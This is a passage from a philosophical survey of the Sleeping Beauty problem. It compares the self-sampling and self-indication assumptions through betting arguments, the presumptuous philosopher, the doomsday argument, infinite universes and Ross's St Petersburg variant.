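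The result depends on including outsiders in the reference class, and a halfer can refuse to include them. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* allows that choice but warns against restricting the class to moments that match one's own. Some cosmological theories describe a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere. If the class contained only matching moments, no observation could favour one such theory over another. Defenders of SSA therefore have a reason, independent of Sleeping Beauty, to use a wider class.

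### Repeated runs and bets

If the repetitions in the frequency argument for 1/3 really happen, the wakings in every other run are outsiders to the present run.

Bostrom describes a case without a coin toss in which the answer of 1/3 doesn't depend on SIA. Beauty lives for three thousand weeks, waking once in each odd-numbered week and twice in each even-numbered week, and is given the drug after every waking. On any waking, her credence that the week is odd should be 1/3. Bostrom notes that this follows from an indifference principle that Lewis and Elga also accept. Beauty knows exactly what her world contains and is uncertain only about where she is in it, so no hypothesis about what the world contains gains probability from having more wakings. Three thousand runs of the coin-toss experiment are very close to this case, so the long-run frequency in those runs supports 1/3 without supporting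 SIA.

The two rules give different answers in a short series of runs. Suppose the researchers run the experiment twice, Beauty cannot tell which run she is in, and "heads" refers to the coin in her present run.

| Coins | Probability | Wakings in all | Wakings in a heads run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |

For two runs of the experiment, SSA with only Beauty's wakings in the reference class averages the fraction of heads wakings over the possible outcomes, which gives 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12. SIA divides the expected number of heads wakings, 1, by the expected number of all wakings, 3, which gives 1/3. The SSA figure falls to 31/80 with three runs and to about 0.349 with ten, while SIA gives 1/3 for any number of runs. Bostrom reaches 5/12 from a "hybrid model" in which a Beauty who goes through only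 one run has credence 1/2 in heads both before and after learning that it is Monday. Getting 1/3 for a single run from frequencies would require counting imaginary wakings as real.

Betting seems to offer firmer support for one third. A bookmaker who knows no more than Beauty has to offer a bet at every waking, since an offer made only on Mondays would tell her the day. Suppose she pays *p* dollars each time for a ticket worth one dollar if the coin lands heads. Her expected gain per run of the experiment is ½(1 − *p*) − ½ × 2*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/3, and she loses money in the long run if she pays more.

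But a halfer can do this calculation too, so the bets Beauty accepts do not reveal her credence. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2, and she assumes she will make the same decision at every waking. She then expects to buy two losing tickets after tails, and again refuses to pay more than 1/3. If her credence is 1/3 and she considers only the ticket in front of her, she reaches the same limit. Armstrong argues that evidential decision theory, which takes account of what a choice indicates about other choices, generally leads to the same decisions when combined with SSA as causal decision theory does when combined with SIA.

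Some philosophers argue for SIA with Dutch books, sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Armstrong objects that these arguments depend on an assumption about how much each copy of Beauty cares about what the others win. This assumption matters most when the copies are different people. Kierland and Monton imagine that Beauty and her duplicate will each suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy. If Beauty wants to minimise the total pain, she has an ethical reason on Sunday to settle on 1/3, even though Kierland and Monton think 1/2 is the right credence. Similarly, betting odds that minimise a group's total losses are a poor guide to what one member should believe.

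### Beauty alone in the universe

With a billion outsiders, the answers from SSA and SIA differ by about two parts in ten billion. A thirder's answer in an ordinary world therefore does not show which rule produced it. If the experiment runs once and nobody else ever exists, SIA still gives 1/3, but SSA gives 1/2.

Dorr argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 in ordinary cases, but 1/2 if she knows that she is the only rational being in the universe and that tails would double the length of her conscious life. He holds that 1/3 is exactly right only when the expected amount of conscious, minimally rational life in the universe does not depend on the coin. Usually the coin makes a negligible difference to that amount.

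This view explains why, in Dorr's version of the original problem, Beauty also wakes on Tuesday after heads, with her memories intact, so that she has two wakings however the coin lands. One of the two matches her present state if the coin lands heads, and both do if it lands tails. SSA therefore gives heads a probability of ½/(½ + 1), which is exactly 1/3, even if she is alone.

Dorr says, crediting Bostrom, that a lone Beauty in the usual version would need an "implausible skewing" of prior credences towards more populous worlds to get 1/3. Under the SSA formula, an answer of exactly 1/3 with M outsiders requires prior odds of M + 2 to M + 1 in favour of tails. These odds are almost even with a million outsiders, but a lone Beauty would need odds of 2 to 1 before taking account of any evidence, even though she knows the coin is fair.

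Dogramaci and colleagues find the same bias in Elga's premises. In their model, the prior probability of a world is the sum of the probabilities of all the places one might occupy in it. If H1, T1 and T2 are the only places and are equally probable, the tails world starts with a probability of 2/3. They consider it strange for a prior to favour one side of a fair coin. Their proposed bias against deceived people can also produce such a prior, so a thirder who uses that bias to resist the doppelganger case still faces the problem.

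Thomas's reply, made in answer to the doomsday argument, is that a prior of this kind belongs to someone who has no idea who or when they are. Since nobody is ever in that position, we should not be much troubled if the right credences there are surprising. People who know where they are set their credences by the chances. Beauty knows where she is on Sunday and again once she learns that it is Monday, and at both times her credence in heads is 1/2. On this view, a lone Beauty should answer 1/3 like any other. Thomas therefore agrees with SIA about her without starting from it, and so does anyone who accepts both of Elga's steps without exception.

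The answer of 1/2 has its own problem, which Bostrom illustrates in an argument against Lewis. Beauty learns that it is Monday and is offered a bet on ten upcoming tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and wakes on a million further days, forgetting each waking. The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. But being told that it is Monday counts heavily against the outcome with a million later wakings, and Lewis's rule gives ten heads a credence of 99.8%. Her expected gain is then $798, so she should accept the bet even though she is almost certain to lose it.

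A lone Beauty who follows SSA and updates by conditional probability gets the same advice. If her reference class also includes a billion outsiders, the shift towards ten heads nearly vanishes and she can sensibly decline. Bostrom's hybrid model lets her decline even when she is alone, because it treats the Beauty who knows it is Monday as a different observer-moment, whose credence need not come from updating the earlier one's credence.

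## The presumptuous philosopher, infinite worlds and the replies

Bostrom's main case against SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have, by 2100, narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two. Everything they know supports both equally. Under one theory, here called Small, the universe contains 10²⁴ observers, and under the other, Large, it contains 10³⁶. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because Large is already about a trillion times more likely.

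The philosopher is applying SIA correctly. Each theory starts at 1/2, and multiplying by the number of observers gives odds of 10³⁶ to 10²⁴, or a trillion to one, in favour of Large. Even after a result a million times more probable on Small than on Large, the odds would still be a million to one for Large. The story's totals include all observers, but the extra ones in Large might all be creatures who can tell that they are not us, and these would not count under SIA as applied to Beauty. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the theories also differ in how many observer-moments match one's own.

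This is the same calculation as in Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Bostrom's name for the case where tails brings a million further wakings and a thirder's credence in heads is 1/1,000,002. If tails brought a trillion wakings in all, Beauty's odds on tails would equal the philosopher's odds on Large. A defender of SIA can therefore reply that thirders have already accepted this verdict, with a coin in place of the physical theory. Bostrom agrees that the cases are alike but concludes that the 1/3 answer is wrong. The likeness alone doesn't show who is right. Thirders can also deny that the cases are alike enough if they treat other people differently from further wakings, or theories differently from coins.

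Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, apply SIA to the open question of how easily intelligent life evolves. Suppose the universe is finite but very large. If life like ours arises in one solar system in a billion, there are about a billion times as many observers as if it arises in one in a billion billion. SIA favours the first hypothesis by that factor before we consider any astronomical evidence. We have not met any aliens, which counts against abundant life, but under SIA we should still be confident that the average galaxy has many inhabited solar systems. Dorr and Arntzenius object to ruling out rare life while we know so little, though they do not find the hypothesis of abundant life unreasonable.

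Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, get the same effect with a multiverse. If universes are independent of one another and alike in their chances, SIA favours a trillion of them over one by a trillion to one. This ratio doesn't depend on how unlikely life is in any single universe, which people who argue for a multiverse usually treat as the crucial evidence. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell are uncomfortable with this result, but they see some sense in it, because the more people there are, the likelier it seems that you would be one of them. They conclude that the discomfort should not be decisive.

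Neal's method of conditioning only on the fact that someone has your exact experiences has the same problem. It also favours populous worlds, because a larger population makes it more likely that someone has those experiences. Dorr and Arntzenius add that once two theories both make this nearly certain, the method can no longer use those experiences to choose between them.

### What it costs to reject SIA

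A Lewisian halfer avoids extreme confidence on waking, but reaches it when she learns the day. In Extreme Sleeping Beauty, learning that it is Monday rules out all but one of the 1,000,001 tails wakings, so her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 1,000,001/1,000,002, even though the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. Beauty the High Roller, the bet on ten heads that Bostrom uses against Lewis, relies on the same shift.

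Applied to the human population, this shift is the doomsday argument. Suppose you know that you are among the first 100 billion humans, and you are comparing two hypotheses, that there will be 100 billion humans in all or 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷). If you reason as a random member of the total, you were certain to be among the first 100 billion under the smaller total, but had only a one in a million chance under the larger. Learning that you are among them therefore favours the smaller total by a million to one. In general, SSA gives each place in the birth order a probability of 1/N when there are N humans in all. SIA first multiplies the prior by N, which cancels the 1/N and leaves the prior unchanged.

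| Humans in all | Prior | SIA's relative bonus | Chance of a place in the first 100 billion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/2 |

In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) argues that every rival to SIA must accept the doomsday argument. If a larger world is no more likely to contain you, then finding that you came early must be evidence for a smaller one. The consequences can be very strange. In one of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. They resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By the doomsday reasoning, Adam can then rest and expect the deer to come. Isaacs and colleagues describe a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200. If it fails, humanity will last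 a billion years, so SSA implies that the device will almost certainly work.

A follower of SSA could leave future people out of the reference class. Adelstein replies that this is oddly parochial and ignores the evidence instead of answering it. Someone who did not yet know their place in history would have to count learning it as evidence, whatever reference class they used.

Dorr and Arntzenius accept the consequence. They defend a rule for finite worlds that is close to SSA. Suppose an incubator fills cell 1 and then, if a coin lands heads, ninety-nine more cells. On their rule, someone who learns that she is in cell 1 should have a credence of only 1/101 in heads. They also accept a result that the physicist Sean Carroll had offered as absurd. If the only possible homes for life were Earth and a planet of the star Tau Ceti, the fact that we are human would be strong evidence against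 ten trillion intelligent lizards on that planet. So they too allow some conclusions about alien life without astronomical evidence. But if the theories with and without the lizards both include quadrillions of observers elsewhere, and agree about how many of them are like us, the lizards make almost no difference to their result. Adding observers unlike us does not weaken SIA's support for abundant life in this way.

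Adelstein argues that SSA is presumptuous too. Suppose archaeologists find good evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us. A follower of SSA would have to tell them that their data must be wrong, because we would be very unlikely to come so late. Under SIA, by contrast, you can never predict an event you know to be in the future from the number of people it would create, because the extra weight SIA gives to larger populations is cancelled by the lower chance of being someone who lives before the event. You can, however, make such inferences about the past. If a poker game a century ago made the universe much more populous only if the players drew a long run of royal flushes, you should think they drew them. Adelstein compares this to inferring from present evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The comparison helps only if one's own existence is evidence in the way a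 document is, which critics of SIA deny.

SIA may also bring back some of the pessimism about our future that it removes. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that if something stops civilisations from spreading through space, SIA favours the view that it strikes after our stage rather than before, because more civilisations then get as far as we have. Adelstein answers that this is bad news but no objection to SIA, and that it may not follow if the universe is infinite. Adelstein also cites a 2002 paper by Olum on the difficulties of avoiding the presumptuous philosopher's verdict, and notes that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković replied to Olum in 2003.

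### Doubting SIA, or splitting the difference

Odds of a trillion to one also require complete certainty that SIA is right. Adelstein, following a 2022 thesis by Joseph Carlsmith, points out that nobody should be so certain about a disputed philosophical rule. Suppose the philosopher gives SIA 95% and SSA 5%, and that SSA leaves the two theories level. The credence in Small is then

0.05 × 1/2 + 0.95 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.025

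The odds on Large are now 39 to 1 instead of a trillion to one, so experiments matter again. A result a thousand times more probable on Small than on Large would raise the credence in both Small and SSA to about 0.96, and the philosopher would conclude that SIA was probably mistaken.

This makes SIA safer to use but does not defend it, since the philosopher listens to the physicists only because of the 5% of their credence that is not in SIA.

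Bostrom proposes a different reply, the hybrid model, in which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. She avoids the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning by staying at 1/2 on waking, and the High Roller's bet by staying there on Monday. The combination seems to violate ordinary conditionalization, because ruling out T2 should raise her credence from 1/2 to Lewis's 2/3.

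Bostrom replies that learning it is Monday does more than rule out T2. H1 and T1 are moments at which Beauty does not know the day, so once she knows it, she is in neither. She then divides her credence afresh between two later moments, one after heads and one after tails, at which she knows that it is Monday. Before she learned the day, she could tell that she was not in either of those later moments, so she gave them no credence. Her earlier credence in heads, conditional on being in one of them, is therefore undefined and cannot conflict with her new credence of 1/2.

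The problem is that the same move could be made whenever evidence arrives, because learning anything puts a person in a new moment. Bostrom regards ordinary conditionalization as a shorthand that is safe when the change of moment doesn't bear on the hypothesis. But to tell when it doesn't, one must already know what the person should believe at the later moment.

*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* uses the Monty Hall problem to show what can go wrong for double halfers, among whom it counts Bostrom. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Beauty wakes only on Monday if it is behind Door 1, only on Tuesday if it is behind Door 2, and on both days if it is behind Door 3. Each time she wakes, she later learns what day it is. Learning that it is Monday rules out Door 2, and learning that it is Tuesday rules out Door 1, but neither rules out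 Door 3.

| Position | Credence in Door 3 on waking | After learning the day |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Double halfer or hybrid model | 1/3 | 1/2 |

On the last line, Beauty's credence in Door 3 goes up whichever day she hears, and she knows beforehand that it will, so it is hard to see why she should wait to raise it. Adelstein makes the same objection to people who try to ignore their early place in history. A late place would prove that the total number of people is large. If an early place is not evidence about the total, then learning one's place can raise one's credence in a large total but never lower it.

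### Infinite worlds

SIA's bonus has no upper limit, so it favors an infinite universe over any finite one. On standard assumptions, an infinite universe contains, with probability 1, infinitely many observer-moments that match yours. As long as its prior is above zero, multiplying by an ever larger number of matching observers brings its posterior as close to 1 as you like. Bostrom notes that cosmologists were trying to find out whether space is finite by measuring its energy density. A follower of SIA could tell them without any measurements that it is infinite, and even two centuries of overwhelming evidence for a finite universe would not change that conclusion.

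Doubt about SIA helps here. Someone who has 5% credence in SSA, and gives a finite universe a 50% chance if SSA is right, has 2.5% credence in a finite universe overall, and evidence can raise that. Adelstein instead accepts the conclusion and goes further, holding that SIA supports the existence of every possible person. Philosophers have reached similar views on other grounds. Lewis, for example, held that all possible worlds are real.

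The comparison with halfers also applies here. Adelstein imagines that Beauty will wake on infinitely many days unless a poker game on the first evening produces ten royal flushes in a row. A halfer who learns that it is the first day becomes certain that the flushes will come, because without them the first day would be only one of infinitely many she might have been in.

Adelstein also tries to make the philosopher's reasoning look natural with an example. There are a googolplex of eggs, each with a possible person inside, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If the occupants could think about this before hatching, anyone who hatched would have excellent evidence that all the eggs hatch. It doesn't seem to matter whether they actually thought about it beforehand.

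The analogy depends on the number of eggs being fixed. Dorr and Arntzenius explain why nothing similar works for populations of every size. For "I exist" to favour hypotheses in proportion to their populations, the probability that I exist, given *n* observers, must be *kn* for some constant *k*. But probabilities cannot exceed 1, so for any positive *k*, this fails once *n* is greater than 1/*k*. If *k* is 10⁻²⁴, for example, the probability is already 1 on Small and would have to be a trillion on Large.

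So SIA cannot in general be a matter of updating on one's existence. Its defenders have to build the bonus into the priors, favouring populous hypotheses even where the known chances are equal. They can still use Thomas's reply about a lone Beauty, that nobody ever occupies the standpoint such a prior describes. But unless they limit how large a population can be, they cannot use the egg example or argue that a larger population was more likely to include you.

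Being certain that the universe is infinite is a more serious problem because SIA then gives no way to compare infinite universes. Suppose each of infinitely many galaxies contains one copy of Beauty if a coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. The number of copies is infinite either way, so the ratio between the two numbers is undefined. For the same reason, experimental results no longer favour one theory over another. Dorr and Arntzenius describe an experiment in which 1 in 20 experimenters get a certain reading according to one theory, and 1 in 1,000 according to another. In finite worlds with equally many experimenters, getting that reading favours the first theory by fifty to one. In infinite worlds, infinitely many people get it on either theory, so the ratio is again undefined.

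One could count within larger and larger regions and see where the ratio settles. Dorr and Arntzenius ask what would make one way of enlarging the regions correct, especially in a relativistic spacetime that may be infinite in both space and time. Isaacs and colleagues state SIA and SSA for worlds with finitely many observers and treat the infinite case as an open problem. SSA uses proportions, which are just as undefined in infinite worlds, so keeping some credence in SSA does not help.

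### Ross's St Petersburg case

In 2010 Jacob Ross described a conflict that arises even if Beauty is certain to wake only finitely often. A random process picks a whole number *n*, starting from 1, with chance 2⁻ⁿ, and Beauty then wakes 2ⁿ times, so she has a 1/2 chance of two wakings, 1/4 of four, 1/8 of eight, and so on. In *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (2013), Weatherson quotes the principle at stake, which is that Beauty's credence in each hypothesis should be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of wakings under it. This is the SIA formula for Beauty. Here 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 for every *n*, so all the hypotheses must get the same credence.

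No such credence is countably additive, because countable additivity would require the credences in this infinite list of exclusive hypotheses to sum to 1. If each hypothesis gets the same positive credence, the sum is infinite, and if each gets 0, the sum is 0. In the formula, Beauty has to divide by the expected number of wakings, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

The replies to the presumptuous philosopher do not address this problem. Pointing out that halfers also reach extreme verdicts does not supply the missing probabilities. Giving SSA a 5% credence does not help either, because the other 95% still has no defined value to contribute. Ross keeps both the thirder principle and countable additivity, and concludes that Beauty sometimes cannot be fully rational. Russell thinks the fault lies in the story. Readers of probability puzzles assume both that unspecified possibilities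 are equally likely and that the probabilities are coherent. These assumptions conflict here, so the story leaves the probabilities unsettled.

A halfer can keep the chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, but *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* argues that this does not make her fully rational either. Suppose every waking is unpleasant, and two teams of researchers have each drawn a number of wakings by Ross's method. Beauty has chosen one team. A judge offers to let her switch to the other team and serve only half its number. She has no reason to prefer either team, so she accepts. Her original team then reveals its number, and the judge lets her go back if she will serve twice that many wakings. Whatever the number is, she accepts, because the expected number with the other team is infinite. She ends up serving twice as many wakings as she would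 have if she had refused both offers. This supports the view that infinite expectations cause the trouble, provided that her dislike of further wakings has no upper limit.

Weatherson instead argues for 1/3 from premises too weak to yield Ross's principle. Ross argued in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity* that an earlier attempt led to the same conflict, and Weatherson conceded that it rested on an equivocation. The new version's two premises are that Beauty's credences should match the chances if this is her first waking, and that they should also match if it is her last. In the original problem, H1 is both the first and the last waking after heads, so the premises yield the same two equalities as Thomas's argument, and 1/3 follows.

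If tails brings three wakings, the premises require equal credence in H1, the first tails waking and the third, but they do not fix the credence in the second. Weatherson's example gives 2/5 to the second and 1/5 to each of the others, where SIA would give 1/4 to all four. Any credence in heads up to 1/3 is compatible with the two premises. A thirder who accepts only these premises avoids Ross's conflict, but cannot yet say what Beauty should believe when tails brings three or more wakings.
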